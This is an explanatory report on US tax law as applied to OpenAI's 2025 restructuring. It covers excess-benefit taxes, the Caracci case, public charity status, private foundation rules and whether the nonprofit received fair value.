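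Anyone who had substantial influence at any time in the five years before a deal is a disqualified person, even if they have since resigned. Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever left the board of OpenAI's nonprofit in November 2023, so both were disqualified persons during the 2025 restructuring and will remain so until at least November 2028. A charity also cannot avoid the tax by giving up its exemption shortly before a deal, because a similar five-year look-back applies to organizations.

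A supplier in which a director holds 10% of the votes does not count as an insider under the ownership test unless other insiders bring the total above 35%. Section 4958 is therefore a poor fit for many of the allegations about directors' outside companies.

### How the IRS measures the excess

The IRS measures the excess by counting property at fair market value and work at the market rate, and it may include work from earlier years. If Sam Altman received a large grant of equity, OpenAI could therefore argue that part of it made up for years of very low pay.

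That argument works only if the charity treated the benefit as pay at the time, for example by reporting it on a tax form or approving it in a written contract. Otherwise, the insider's work generally can't be counted against the benefit, and the whole benefit is excess.

Suppose a charity gives its chief executive $1 billion of shares for work worth $400 million:

| Item | Calculation | Amount |
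|---|---|---|
| Excess benefit | $1 billion minus $400 million | $600 million |
| First tax on the executive | 25% of the excess | $150 million |
| Second tax on the executive, without repayment | 200% of the excess | $1.2 billion |
| Tax on managers who knowingly approved the deal | 10% of the excess, up to a ceiling | $20,000 |

An executive who repays nothing owes $1.35 billion in taxes, more than the whole grant. To avoid the second tax, the executive must repay the charity $600 million with interest by the day the IRS mails a formal notice of the first tax or assesses it, whichever comes first. But an executive who fights the case in court can generally avoid the second tax by repaying within 90 days after the decision becomes final. According to the Congressional Research Service, the IRS may also cancel the first tax if the executive repaid in time and had reasonable cause for the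 mistake.

The repayment must be in cash, unless the charity agrees to take back the property. A promissory note does not count. Returned shares count at their value on the date of the deal or the date of return, whichever is lower, so an executive cannot return fewer shares because their value has risen.

An executive who repays in cash may still profit from the overpayment. If the shares double in value before repayment, the executive holds $2 billion of shares, pays $750 million in repayment and tax, and keeps $1.25 billion before interest. A fair grant of $400 million would have grown to only $800 million. The IRS could demand more, because the law requires the insider to leave the charity no worse off than if the insider had met the highest fiduciary standards. But the regulation's repayment formula adds only interest to the original excess, and the interest can be as low as the federal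 government's published rate. The tax therefore deters overpayment in cash much better than overpayment in fast-growing shares.

The managers' tax is a weak deterrent at this scale. A 10 percent tax on $600 million would be $60 million, but the managers together owe at most $20,000. The IRS must also prove that they knew the deal gave an excess benefit. A director who opposed the deal owes nothing, and one who relied on a reasoned written opinion from a lawyer, accountant or independent appraiser usually owes nothing either.

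### How a charity can protect a deal

The IRS presumes that a deal is fair if the charity follows three steps. Directors with no conflict of interest must approve the deal in advance, rely on suitable data about comparable deals, and record their reasons by their next meeting or within 60 days of the final action, whichever is later. The IRS can then challenge the deal only if it has enough contrary evidence to outweigh the data.

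An AI lab would easily find suitable data, because the IRS accepts written offers from competitors as evidence of what a person's work is worth, and rival labs make very large offers. The first step is harder at a company whose directors do business with it and with each other. A director has a conflict if the deal affects their material financial interests, or if they approve a benefit for a colleague who has approved, or will approve, one for them. A conflicted director may answer the board's questions but must leave before the debate and the vote.

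The other protection exempts newcomers from section 4958 on fixed payments under their first contract with a charity, if they were not disqualified persons just before signing. This follows the reasoning of *United Cancer Council*, in which the appeals court decided that an outsider who had negotiated favorable terms was not an insider. The payments can be very large and can depend on revenue, as long as a formula sets them and nobody has discretion over the amount.

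Brockman and Sutskever could not have used this exception for equity they received in 2019, because they were already on the nonprofit's board. A later recruit might have used it, but changing the amount payable by more than an incidental amount creates a new contract. Exchanging capped units for uncapped shares looks like such a change, so anyone who had become an insider by 2025 probably lost its protection.

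### When a subsidiary's payments count

The regulation under section 4958 treats a benefit from a company that the charity controls as coming from the charity. Otherwise, a charity could avoid section 4958 by having a subsidiary pay its insiders. Control means owning more than half of the stock, by vote or by value, as it does under the rule on royalties from subsidiaries. The OpenAI Foundation's 26% stake is too small by value, but its power to appoint the directors of OpenAI Group PBC probably meets the test by vote.

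Control matters much more here than for royalties. If the Foundation controls the company, the IRS can examine every salary, share grant and purchase through which the company benefits one of the Foundation's insiders. The company's board could also establish the presumption of fairness, because the Code of Federal Regulations' *Rebuttable presumption that a transaction is not an excess benefit transaction* (2019) allows approval by a controlled entity. If the Foundation does not control the company, the IRS would have to trace the benefit to the Foundation another way, for instance by showing that the company merely passed on the Foundation's money.

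If the Foundation controls OpenAI Group PBC, an insider could also have to repay the charity more than the charity lost. If the company gave an insider $600 million too much, the Foundation's 26% share of the loss would be about $156 million, but the regulation, read literally, would require the insider to pay the Foundation the full $600 million. No court has dealt with a controlled company that outsiders mostly own.

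### The Caracci family's home-health agencies

The first court case on section 4958 concerned a family business in Mississippi. Joyce Caracci, a nurse, and her husband Victor started the Sta-Home agencies in the 1970s to care for sick and elderly people at home. Medicare then required such agencies to be tax-exempt. By 1995 the three agencies had about $44 million in annual revenue, at least 95% of it from Medicare and Medicaid, the public health insurance programs. Medicare reimbursed costs without allowing a profit, and it rejected about 0.7% of the costs Sta-Home claimed, so the agencies tended to lose more money as they grew.

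The family expected a new payment system to make matters worse, and banks were reluctant to lend to nonprofit agencies. On its lawyer's advice, the family moved all the charities' assets into three new companies owned by family members, which took over the charities' debts in return. The transfer took effect on 1 October 1995. Congress later made section 4958 retroactive to a date less than three weeks before the transfer.

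In 1999 the IRS claimed that the family had gained $18.5 million and demanded more than $250 million in penalty taxes. The demand was so large because the agency billed each of five relatives for the full tax and then charged the same amount again to the three companies. Since they were jointly liable, the IRS could have collected the tax only once.

In *Caracci v. Commissioner of Internal Revenue* (2002), Judge David Laro of the U.S. Tax Court estimated what investors would pay for the business using a revenue multiple based on publicly traded health companies. He valued the assets at $18.675 million and the debts at $13.511 million, leaving an excess of $5.164 million. The penalty taxes nominally totaled $69.7 million, or about $11.6 million counting each tax only once. Laro let the charities keep their exemption, however, because Congress had meant the new taxes to replace revocation in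 most cases.

The family appealed and won completely. In *Caracci v. Commissioner of Internal Revenue* (2006), the Fifth Circuit found errors from the beginning of the case. The IRS had based its demand on a preliminary memo that ignored the debts the family's companies had taken over. It had hurried partly because time was running out and partly to stop the family from reducing the penalties by repaying the supposed excess. It then defended the figures until the trial, when its own expert called them "erroneous".

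That expert had never worked on home health care. He spent two days in Mississippi, one of them in a hotel room tracking down lost luggage. The family's expert, whom the IRS had tried to hire first, spent eight weeks there and concluded that the debts exceeded the assets. The appeals court held that the IRS had to prove its figures once it admitted they were wrong, and that it had failed. It also rejected the Tax Court's comparison with solvent public companies that could make profits. In its view, no sensible buyer would pay millions of dollars for a business that would keep losing money.

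The appeals court was right about the IRS's conduct, but its valuation is less convincing. Laro had pointed out that agencies like Sta-Home were selling for substantial sums even when they lost money. Eight of the 13 agencies the family's expert had used for comparison were losing money, and the expert had written in 1997 that such agencies sold for about as much as profitable ones. Mississippi had also stopped issuing new licenses, so new entrants had to buy an existing agency. Joyce's son Michael, Sta-Home's chief executive, had lobbied to keep that restriction, which suggests that he thought the licenses were valuable. The Fifth Circuit did not really answer this evidence and relied mainly on the principle that intangible assets add no value to a company if they earn nothing.

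### Valuing an AI company under the same rule

If a court applied that principle mechanically to an AI lab, it would value the lab's models, brand and research staff at zero for as long as the lab lost money, even while investors paid billions of dollars for its shares. A court would probably refuse to do so, because OpenAI sets its own prices and has sold shares to many investors, whereas Sta-Home could not raise its prices and had no likely buyer.

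Those share sales make OpenAI's recent equity easier to value than Sta-Home's assets were. The 2019 grants are much harder to value, because the company had almost no revenue then. Even when the share price is clear, the IRS has to value the insider's work. For a founder whose departure might cause the company to fail, experts' estimates of that work's value could reasonably differ by hundreds of millions of dollars.

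*Caracci* suggests that in such a dispute the side with the better appraisal has a large advantage. Even an imperfect appraisal made at the time of the transfer can help more in court than a better argument made years later. The Caraccis had two such appraisals, and the appeals court called their approach "careful and conscientious", though in the Tax Court's less flattering account, the family's own tax adviser had worried that the appraisals neglected intangible assets. Mondaq's *Litigating Excess Benefit Cases* concludes that charities should hire experienced lawyers and appraisers even if the IRS later disagrees with their advice.

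The IRS does better when no valuation is needed. In *Farr v. Commissioner* (2018), the Tax Court treated cash withdrawals and personal purchases from a charity's bank account as excess benefits, and an appeals court affirmed. At a hybrid AI lab, the largest gains are in equity, where the IRS's case is hardest to prove because the equity must be valued.

### The separate tax on pay above $1 million

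Section 4960 of the tax code taxes high pay even if it is fair. An exempt organization's employer group owes 21% of whatever it pays a covered employee above $1 million in a year. The employer owes the tax rather than the employee, as the accounting firm RSM notes.

When Congress created the tax in 2017, it covered an organization's five highest-paid employees each year and anyone who had previously been on that list. In 2025 Congress extended it to nearly all employees and many former ones, for tax years beginning after 31 December 2025, according to GRF's *Regulatory Changes to Section 4960*. In June 2026 the IRS said in Notice 2026-36 that it intended to keep certain exceptions to the tax, according to Ropes & Gray's *IRS Announces Intent to Issue Regulations on Expanded Executive Compensation Excise Tax* (2026). One exception broadly applies to people who do a small amount of unpaid work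 for a charity while a related company pays them.

OpenAI Group PBC is not an exempt organization, so the tax does not cover a researcher who works only for the company, whatever the salary. The tax can apply to pay from the company only if the Foundation also employs the person receiving it. Goodwin (2025) explains that the law then adds up that person's pay from the charity and its "related organizations". A company is related if the charity controls it, under the same test of control.

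Suppose the Foundation controls the company, they jointly pay an employee $10 million, and no exception applies. The tax would be 21% of the $9 million above the $1 million threshold, or $1.89 million, and the two employers would split it in proportion to what each paid. Serving as a Foundation director does not by itself make someone an employee, but serving as an officer generally does. Altman's reported pay for 2024 was far below the threshold, so the tax would matter for him only if he were a Foundation employee and received valuable equity as pay.

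Section 4960 is unlikely to restrain pay at a hybrid AI lab. A company that competes with Google for staff would probably treat the tax as a cost of hiring, and its shareholders would bear most of that cost.

### Applying the rules to founders' equity

The IRS could settle the question of control by ruling on whether the sole right to appoint directors counts as more than half of a company's votes. The dates of the OpenAI founders' grants matter just as much. An excess benefit generally arises when the insider can no longer forfeit the shares, unless the insider chose to be taxed when they were granted, as founders often do. The IRS normally has three years to impose the tax from the date the charity files its return for that year, or six if the return did not disclose the deal. It is probably too late to tax equity that the founders received outright in 2019, but the IRS could still examine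 equity that vested later.

The exchange of capped units for shares in October 2025 is well within the time limit. The IRS would need the rate of exchange, an appraisal of each founder's units just before the exchange, and the minutes showing who approved the rate. If disinterested directors relied on a sound appraisal, the IRS would have to produce a better one. If directors set the rate for their own units, OpenAI could not rely on the presumption of fairness. Even then, the founders would owe the tax only if their new shares were worth more than what they gave up.

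## Whether the parent is a public charity or a private foundation

Section 4958 covers the OpenAI Foundation's insiders because the Foundation is a public charity. If it became a private foundation, a stricter set of penalty taxes would replace section 4958. Congress enacted those taxes in 1969, largely because rich families were using foundations to keep control of their companies while giving little to charity. The OpenAI Foundation has no founding family, but it controls one very valuable company and has so far given away a tiny fraction of its wealth.

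Under section 509 of the tax code, every section 501(c)(3) organization is a private foundation unless it fits an exception. Churches, schools and hospitals qualify as public charities because of what they do. The trust that controls the Hershey chocolate company also qualifies this way because it exists to run a school. Other charities must qualify through their funding or their ties to other charities.

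### The routes to public charity status

Most publicly supported charities use the one-third test. A charity adds up five years of gifts, grants, interest, dividends and similar income, and at least a third of that total must come from the public. Gifts from governments and other publicly supported charities count in full. Gifts from any other donor count as public only up to 2% of the total. The calculation excludes gains from selling investments.

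A few large donors can therefore cause a charity to fail the public support test. Suppose it receives $10 million over five years, $9 million from one person and $1 million from thousands of small donors. Only $200,000 of the large gift counts as public support, so the charity's public support is 12%. Investment income also lowers the percentage because it counts toward total support but not public support.

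A charity with at least 10% public support can still qualify as a public charity under the facts-and-circumstances test, as Mozilla did. It must show that it continually tries to attract public money. The IRS also considers factors such as whether its board represents the wider community.

Section 509(a)(2) suits museums, theaters and other charities that charge for their charitable work. More than a third of their support must come from gifts, membership fees and sales related to their purpose, with limits on how much of each customer's money counts. No more than a third may come from investments and unrelated businesses. An AI charity that sold access to its own models might qualify if the sales furthered its purpose. OpenAI's sales belong to the company, so they do not help the Foundation qualify.

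Finally, a charity can qualify as a supporting organization by working for one or more public charities that have a real say in how it operates. In the closest form, the supported charities typically choose most of its directors. The looser forms allow more independence, but one of them, like private foundation status, comes with a payout requirement (at least 3.5% of investment assets) and a limit on business holdings. The OpenAI Foundation chooses its own grantees and answers to none of them, so it would have to give up much of its independence to qualify.

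### How secure the Foundation's status is

After the 2025 restructuring and name change, some commentators speculated that OpenAI's nonprofit had become a private foundation, but Aprill rejects that view.

On its 2024 return, OpenAI claimed public charity status under the one-third test. It reported public support of 86.75%, down from 98.78% a year earlier, though the calculation is based on surprisingly little money.

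| Year | Gifts | Interest and similar income |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $2,661,461 | $96,633 |
| 2021 | $3,066 | $8,662 |
| 2022 | $1,611 | $42,874 |
| 2023 | $5,023,159 | $340,089 |
| 2024 | $4,433 | $686,838 |
| Total | $7,693,730 | $1,175,096 |

Nearly all the gifts arrived in two years. The 2% limit was about $177,000 per donor, and OpenAI reported no gifts above it. The $5 million given in 2023 therefore came either from at least 29 donors or, more likely, partly from other public charities, whose gifts are not subject to the limit. If one donor subject to the limit had given all of it, public support would have been 32%, just short of a third.

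A charity that passes the test in one year keeps its status for the next year, so the 2024 result also covers 2025. For 2026, the Foundation needs to pass the test using its figures for either 2025 or 2026.

The restructuring alone should not have lowered the ratio, because exchanging one investment for another is not a gift. The Foundation's grants could have lowered it, depending on how they were funded. The Foundation began 2025 with about $14 million and awarded about $41 million, EconoTimes and Slashdot reported, so it needed roughly $27 million more if it paid those grants by December. Selling shares or borrowing would not change the ratio. If the company donated the money, public support for 2021 to 2025 would fall to about 17%, and the Foundation would need to pass the facts-and-circumstances test. It raised $4,433 in gifts in 2024, so it would have trouble showing that it continually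 seeks public support.

Interest on cash is another threat to the Foundation's public charity status. If the Foundation sold $1 billion of shares in 2026 and held the proceeds for a year at 4% interest, the $40 million it earned would lower its public support percentage to about 11%. The 2023 gifts also drop out of the five-year window in 2028.

Gifts from OpenAI's founders would make it harder for the OpenAI Foundation to qualify as a public charity. According to UCLA Law's *Anthropic, OpenAI Tax-Exempt IPO Move to Stoke Congress' Ire*, the founders of Anthropic and OpenAI have pledged to donate large portions of their stock to charity after the companies go public. If one of them gave $1 billion of that stock to the OpenAI Foundation, almost none of the gift would count as public support. A charity may leave an unusually large gift out of the calculation, but generally only if the donor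 is not an insider.

The Foundation can manage these risks. Its shares have paid no dividends so far, and it can wait to sell them until grants are due. Each extra $1 million from small donors or other public charities would offset $2 million of interest. Since gains on shares don't count, a charity with $167 billion could keep its public status by raising a few million dollars a year. That would become much harder if OpenAI Group PBC started paying dividends. A 1% dividend on the Foundation's $140 billion of equity would be $1.4 billion a year, and the Foundation would need about $700 million a year from the public to keep public support at one-third of its total support.

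The parent's public charity status looks safe through 2025 and manageable for some years after that, but it depends more on careful cash management than on broad public backing.

### Investment tax and self-dealing

A private foundation pays a 1.39% tax on its net investment income, including gains on shares. If it sold $8.35 billion of stock that had cost it almost nothing, it would owe about $116 million. The House of Representatives voted in 2025 to raise the rate to 10% for the largest foundations, which would have increased the tax on that sale to $835 million, but the Senate dropped the increase.

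The self-dealing rule would change much more. A public charity may deal with its insiders at a fair price. A private foundation may still pay them reasonable salaries, but with few exceptions it may not buy from, sell to or lend to a disqualified person, even on terms that favor the foundation. The insider owes a tax of 10% of the amount involved for each year until the deal is undone, and 200% if nobody undoes it. The foundation can also lose its exemption. In *Determination Letter 202607022* (2026), the IRS revoked a foundation's exemption over loans to companies owned by a founder.

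Large donors to a private foundation count as disqualified persons. In February 2025 Elon Musk, a large donor to OpenAI's nonprofit, led a group that offered $97.4 billion for the nonprofit's assets, and the board refused. If the nonprofit had been a private foundation, the board could not have sold the assets to Musk at any price.

The rule also covers deals by a company that the foundation controls. If the Foundation's right to choose OpenAI Group PBC's directors counted as control, a director's own company could be barred from buying OpenAI's services, even at the list price. The IRS would not have to prove an overpayment, which is difficult to do under section 4958. But the rule has the same 35% ownership threshold as section 4958, so it would not cover many of the directors' outside investments either.

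### What a 5% payout would require

A private foundation has until the end of the following year to make each year's 5% payout. A 5% payout on $167 billion is $8.35 billion, roughly what the Gates Foundation spends in a year and about 200 times what the OpenAI Foundation granted in 2025.

The $8.35 billion figure applies the year-end value to the whole year. A foundation averages the monthly values of its cash and listed shares, but can value unlisted shares like OpenAI's once a year. It excludes 1.5% of its assets as a cash reserve and counts each asset only for the part of the year it owned that asset. The Foundation received its new shares on 28 October 2025, so it held them for 65 days of that year.

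| Assumption | Required payout |
|---|---|
| The full $167 billion, held all year | $8.35 billion |
| The same, less the 1.5% cash reserve | $8.22 billion |
| The $140.2 billion of equity only, without rights to further shares | $7.01 billion |
| The full $167 billion, held for 65 days | $1.49 billion |
| A 26% stake at OpenAI's $852 billion valuation, held all year | $11.1 billion |

The 65-day figure is too low for 2025, because the Foundation held its old interest in the capped-profit company until October and would have had to count that as well. The value of that interest is disputed. Every row also depends on an estimated share price, since OpenAI is not publicly traded.

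The OpenAI Foundation's giving has grown quickly. Almost all of the 2025 total was a single round of $40.5 million for 208 community groups, according to the Foundation's *Update on the People-First AI Fund*, which also announced $9.5 million in further grants and another $50 million for 2026. *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* (Taylor, 2026) describes how the Foundation was starting to use its new resources. At the time, it planned to spend at least $1 billion within a year across four program areas, according to The Next Web's *The OpenAI Foundation plans to spend at least $1 billion this year*.

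By early December the Foundation had approved $1 billion in grants over eight months and paid out several hundred million dollars, according to IT之家's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), on a Chinese technology site. Only the money paid out would normally count toward a private foundation's required payout, although the IRS can approve counting money set aside for a specific project. Even if the Foundation had paid the full $1 billion, it would have met about 12% of the required $8.35 billion. At the required rate, it would spend its $25 billion commitment in three years.

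### The limit on business holdings

A private foundation and its disqualified persons together may hold no more than 20% of a company's voting stock. The limit is 35% if the foundation can show that unrelated people effectively control the company.

The rules normally measure voting stock by the power to elect directors, which only the Foundation's Class N stock carries. By this measure the Foundation holds 100% of the votes, so its excess is much larger than its 26% stake suggests. To comply, it would have to give up control of OpenAI.

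The holdings limit could end the Foundation's power over safety without making it give up much money. If an independent charity took over the Class N stock, the Foundation's ordinary shares would count as nonvoting, and it could keep all of them as long as its insiders stayed under the voting limit. If OpenAI abolished the Class N stock instead, the ordinary shareholders would choose the board, and the Foundation could keep its 26% stake by showing that unrelated shareholders were in control.

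A foundation normally has five years to dispose of excess holdings it receives by gift. The IRS can grant a five-year extension if the holding is unusually large or complicated and the foundation has made a serious effort to sell, and it did so in *Foundation Granted Additional Time to Sell Excess Business Holdings* (2025). The statute does not plainly cover a charity that already owned the shares when it lost its public charity status, so the Foundation would want a ruling before relying on ten years. After the deadline, it would owe 10% of the value of the excess each year, and eventually 200% if it had not complied.

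The Foundation could argue that the limit does not apply to OpenAI Group PBC. The law exempts a business that is substantially related to the foundation's charitable purpose and leaves shares in such a business out of the payout calculation. If selling AI furthers OpenAI's mission in the sense the tax code requires, the Foundation could keep control and avoid nearly all of the $8.35 billion. The IRS would probably resist, given how it has treated software charities. The dispute over exempt purpose would then determine whether the two most expensive foundation rules applied.

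### The exception for Newman's Own

When the actor Paul Newman died in 2008, his foundation inherited his food company, Newman's Own. The foundation faced a deadline to sell most of the company until Congress added section 4943(g) to the tax code in 2018. That section lets a foundation own a whole business under strict conditions, but OpenAI fits those conditions poorly.

| Condition | OpenAI's position |
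|---|---|
| The foundation owns all the voting stock | Arguable: only Class N elects directors, but ordinary shares may carry other votes |
| It did not buy its interest | Arguable: it exchanged an older interest for the shares |
| The company distributes all its net operating income to the foundation, after reasonable reserves | Fails once there are profits, because private holders own 74% |
| Most of the foundation's directors are not directors or officers of the company | Fails if nine of the 11 still serve on both boards |
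| No large donor to the foundation, or member of a donor's family, works for or helps run the company, or owes it money | Depends on who gave the early donations |

The Foundation could fix the board overlap by appointing new directors, but it could not meet the profit condition without taking away the other shareholders' returns. The company was structured to have investors so that it could offer those returns. Congress wrote the exception for a business that belongs entirely to charity, so it is of little use to a hybrid AI lab.

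### Whether an AI charity should face the foundation rules

Critics of the present arrangement want the Foundation to behave more like other large funders. The Chronicle of Philanthropy reported that they compare it with the Novo Nordisk Foundation, the Danish charity that controls the drugmaker of the same name. The Danish foundation has an independent board and makes large, predictable grants every year. It controls the company with little more than a quarter of the shares because its shares carry extra votes. An American private foundation could not normally hold that position.

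Eldar and Orberg, scholars at Berkeley and Copenhagen Business School, think American law limits private foundations too strictly, while letting other nonprofits control businesses with too few safeguards against outside investors' influence. They propose making it easier to run a business for a charitable cause where the risk of mission drift is relatively low.

The case for a payout rule is fairly good. In 2025 the Foundation granted about 0.025% of its year-end wealth, and federal tax law doesn't require it to give faster. But it held the shares for only two months of that year, and giving away $8 billion well takes staff and plans it was only starting to acquire. A payout that rose over several years would answer that objection. Selling shares regularly would also spread the Foundation's risk, but it would give the Foundation another reason to care about the share price, which is awkward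 for a body that may need to delay a product.

Self-dealing rules would help most with the directors' outside businesses. They would also stop some deals that benefit the charity, but Congress accepted that drawback in 1969 because a ban is much easier to enforce than a fair-price test. The same reasoning seems sound for a charity whose directors' companies are important customers of its business.

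The holdings limit fits the OpenAI Foundation badly. It protects charities from owners who use them to keep control of a business, but the public's interest in the Foundation comes largely from its power to overrule its business on safety. A rule that left the Foundation with $167 billion and no vote would produce the kind of sale that Not for Private Gain warned about in its Manhattan Project comparison. Congress could apply the payout and self-dealing rules to public charities that control large companies, without the holdings limit. Someone who thinks the Foundation's control is mostly nominal would worry less about applying all three.

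### What the next returns could settle

The support schedules for 2025 and 2026 will show how close the Foundation is to losing its public charity status. The most important entries are company donations, interest on cash and any gifts above the 2% limit. If public support stays above a third of total support without new gifts from the company or its founders, Aprill's conclusion will be hard to dispute. If it falls between 10% and a third, the Foundation will have to explain in writing how it seeks support from the public.

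The IRS could settle the consequences in advance with two rulings, one on whether Class N stock counts as all of the company's voting stock and one on whether selling general-purpose AI is a business related to the Foundation's purpose.

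## Whether the charity received fair value in the 2025 restructuring

Almost all of the OpenAI Foundation's wealth comes from an exchange on 28 October 2025, when it swapped its old rights in OpenAI's business for ordinary shares, a warrant and new voting rights. The main question under federal tax law is whether what it received was worth as much as what it gave up.

### When a charity may sell what it owns

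A charity may sell or exchange anything it owns, including control of a company, if it receives fair market value and keeps the proceeds for exempt purposes. Beaty (2024) reported in *OpenAI may have exceeded the limits of its split corporate structure* that experts did not know which assets OpenAI's nonprofit owned, what they were worth, or what price it should get for giving up control. Bret Taylor promised that the nonprofit would receive "full value" for its stake in any restructuring.

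If the price was too low, the federal response depends on who gained. An insider would owe the penalty tax on excess benefits, as the IRS claimed in *Caracci*. An outside investor would owe nothing unless the IRS could show that the investor had substantial influence over the charity. Otherwise the IRS would have to argue that the charity had served private interests, and it could then revoke the exemption of a charity that had already lost money on the deal. State attorneys general are better placed to recover the money, because they can sue on the public's behalf.

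A charity does not need IRS approval before such a deal. It can ask for a private ruling, but the IRS ordinarily declines to rule on questions of fact such as the market value of property. The nonprofit lawyer Andrew Steinberg told Beaty that regulators look mainly at how a board reached its decision and often defer to directors who have nothing to gain from it.

The charity probably owed no tax on the exchange. The tax code generally exempts a charity's capital gains, so even a large gain on its old rights would have been tax-free. For taxable holders, section 351 postpones the tax when those who transfer property to a corporation in exchange for its stock together own at least 80% of the corporation afterwards. If OpenAI's operating company already counted as a corporation, the rules on corporate reorganizations could have had a similar effect. OpenAI has not published the tax steps it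 used.

### What the nonprofit gave up and received

Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) compares the old and new terms. The table combines this comparison with the agreement OpenAI signed with the California Attorney General (2025).

| Subject | Before the exchange | After the exchange |
|---|---|---|
| Profit | Everything above the caps, plus a small capped claim | 26% of the shares, plus a warrant for more |
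| Control | Full management of the business | Sole power to appoint directors, a veto over some major changes, and power to halt a model's release |
| Company's duty | Mission ahead of profit in every decision | Mission alone on safety and security; a balance of interests elsewhere |
| AGI | Reserved for the nonprofit to govern | No special right to govern it |
| Services from the company | Not public | Free staff, technology and support that the Foundation reasonably needs |

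The new control rights are also weaker than the old ones because holders of two-thirds of the company's shares can now remove directors, though no more than a third of the board in any 12 months. The Foundation's own board decides whether to give up the Foundation's Class N stock. If it did, federal law would again require a fair price.

Microsoft's earlier license excluded AGI. *OpenAI completes for-profit restructuring and grants Microsoft a 27% stake* (Nolan, 2025) reports that the new deal gives Microsoft access to OpenAI's technology, including AGI models, through 2032. OpenAI also agreed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. In return, Microsoft gave up its exclusive right to supply OpenAI's cloud computing.

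### When 26% is worth more than everything above the caps

Let X be the total that the company eventually pays its owners, and C the total that the capped holders could receive. The old terms gave the charity whatever was left of X after C, while the new terms give it 26% of X.

```
Old terms:    charity receives  X - C     (nothing if X is below C)
New terms:    charity receives  0.26X

Equal when:   X - C = 0.26X
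              0.74X = C
              X     = C / 0.74
```

If C is $1 trillion, both sets of terms give the charity $351 billion when the company pays out about $1.35 trillion.

| Total payout | Charity's part, old terms | Charity's part, new terms |
|---|---|---|
| $500 billion | None | $130 billion |
| $1 trillion | None | $260 billion |
| $1.351 trillion | $351 billion | $351 billion |
| $2 trillion | $1 trillion | $520 billion |
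| $5 trillion | $4 trillion | $1.3 trillion |

The new terms are better for the charity if OpenAI does moderately well and much worse if it does extremely well. The charity used to own every dollar above the caps on investors' returns, and it now owns 26 cents of each.

This simplified model omits the warrant, the value of control, and the charity's own claim below the caps, which was about 2% of the capped total. It also omits dilution, which affects both sides of the comparison. New shares reduce the Foundation's 26%, but under the old terms new investors would have had their own capped claims, which would have increased C.

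Timing matters more than any of these. The real capped total seems to have been far below $1 trillion. David Schizer, Musk's expert witness, put it at $275 billion after the 2023 investment, and the columnist Matt Levine had estimated about $272 billion, according to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*. But Microsoft's limit was due to rise by 20% a year from 2025. The next table assumes that every holder's limit rose at that rate and that OpenAI paid none of them in the meantime.

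| Annual increases before any payout | Capped total | Payout at which old and new terms are equal |
|---|---|---|
| None | $275 billion | $372 billion |
| Five | $684 billion | $925 billion |
| Ten | $1.7 trillion | $2.3 trillion |
| Fifteen | $4.2 trillion | $5.7 trillion |

If OpenAI took 15 years to pay its owners, the charity would do better with its 26% stake than under the rising caps unless the company paid out more than $5.7 trillion. A payout that large is possible, because a company worth $500 billion that grew by 20% a year would be worth $7.7 trillion after 15 years. The increases in the caps hurt the charity only if OpenAI grew more slowly than the caps did.

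The warrant restores some of what the charity lost at very high valuations. Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI’s Nonprofit Era* cites a report in The Information that at a $5 trillion valuation, the warrant could bring the Foundation shares worth hundreds of billions of dollars. With its 26% stake, the Foundation might then hold $1.5 trillion or more. The old terms would have left the charity about $4.3 trillion after five annual increases, but only about $0.8 trillion after fifteen.

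Not For Private Gain also objects that the warrant, by rewarding a tenfold rise in the share price within 15 years, gives the Foundation a reason to prefer speed when caution might serve the public better.

### Offers, appraisals and share prices

Press reports in January 2025 put the nonprofit's planned stake at about $30 billion. Not For Private Gain calculates that this was between 9% and 19% of the company, depending on the valuation used. A month later, Elon Musk's group bid $97.4 billion for the nonprofit's assets. That was 62% of OpenAI's latest completed valuation, $157 billion, but only 29% of the $340 billion valuation it was reportedly seeking from new investors.

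OpenAI's lawyers called the bid a sham by a competitor and argued that it was irrelevant because the nonprofit was not giving up control. They had a point, since Musk's group wanted all of the nonprofit's control and the Foundation kept a good part of it. A rival might also overpay to stop a competitor, or make an offer it does not expect anyone to accept. But the bid still made $30 billion look very low.

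The charity's stake grew from there. Public Citizen's *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings* urged the attorneys general to reject a plan for a $100 billion stake, and the final figure was $130 billion. OpenAI's rising valuation explains only part of the increase. A stake of 9% to 19% in a $500 billion company would have been worth $44 billion to $96 billion, so the charity's percentage must have grown too.

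The $500 billion valuation was set when current and former employees sold $6.6 billion of shares to outside investors a few weeks before the restructuring closed, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI now worth $500 billion* (2025). The sale is decent evidence of what the new shares were worth, but weaker evidence for the old rights, because OpenAI and Microsoft had already announced their provisional agreement and the buyers probably expected the caps to be removed.

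Nobody has published a fairness opinion, a letter in which a financial adviser judges whether a price falls within a reasonable range. OpenAI says independent financial advisers assisted the nonprofit's board, which approved the terms unanimously. Delaware's attorney general hired the investment bank Moelis & Company to analyze the deal, but the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) gives no valuation.

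California's agreement is limited evidence that the charity received fair value. According to the agreement, the California Attorney General agreed not to object based solely on OpenAI's information and representations, including that the deal was "fair or reasonable from a financial point of view" to the nonprofit. That standard is also arguably looser than fair market value.

The Musk trial did not produce a valuation either. Musk asked for up to $134 billion for the nonprofit and an order unwinding the restructuring, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI*. Schizer testified that the nonprofit had given up significant value in both 2023 and 2025, the Piedmont Exedra reported. The judge dismissed Musk's claims as filed too late, so the court never had to rule on Schizer's opinion.

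The stake has gained value since then. It was worth $140.2 billion at the end of 2025, and Not For Private Gain put it at close to $200 billion in September 2026. The legal test depends on what both sides could have known in October 2025. The later gains don't show that the exchange was fair, because the old rights would have gained value too, probably faster.

### Why the charity may have been underpaid

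The share price allows a rough test that needs no forecast of OpenAI's profits. If all the claims on the company were worth $500 billion, and the caps limited the capped holders to $275 billion, the charity's old rights were worth at least the remaining $225 billion. The charity received $130 billion of shares and a warrant worth $26.8 billion at year-end, or about $157 billion. On these figures, it received at least $68 billion too little.

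The true shortfall could be much larger, because the capped holders would collect their full $275 billion only if OpenAI succeeded. If the company had a 10% chance of paying out $5 trillion and a 90% chance of paying nothing, its average payout would be $500 billion, which matches the valuation. The capped holders' 10% chance of receiving $275 billion would be worth $27.5 billion, and the charity's old claim would be worth the other $472.5 billion. The charity therefore gave away more if OpenAI's value depends heavily on a small chance of enormous success.

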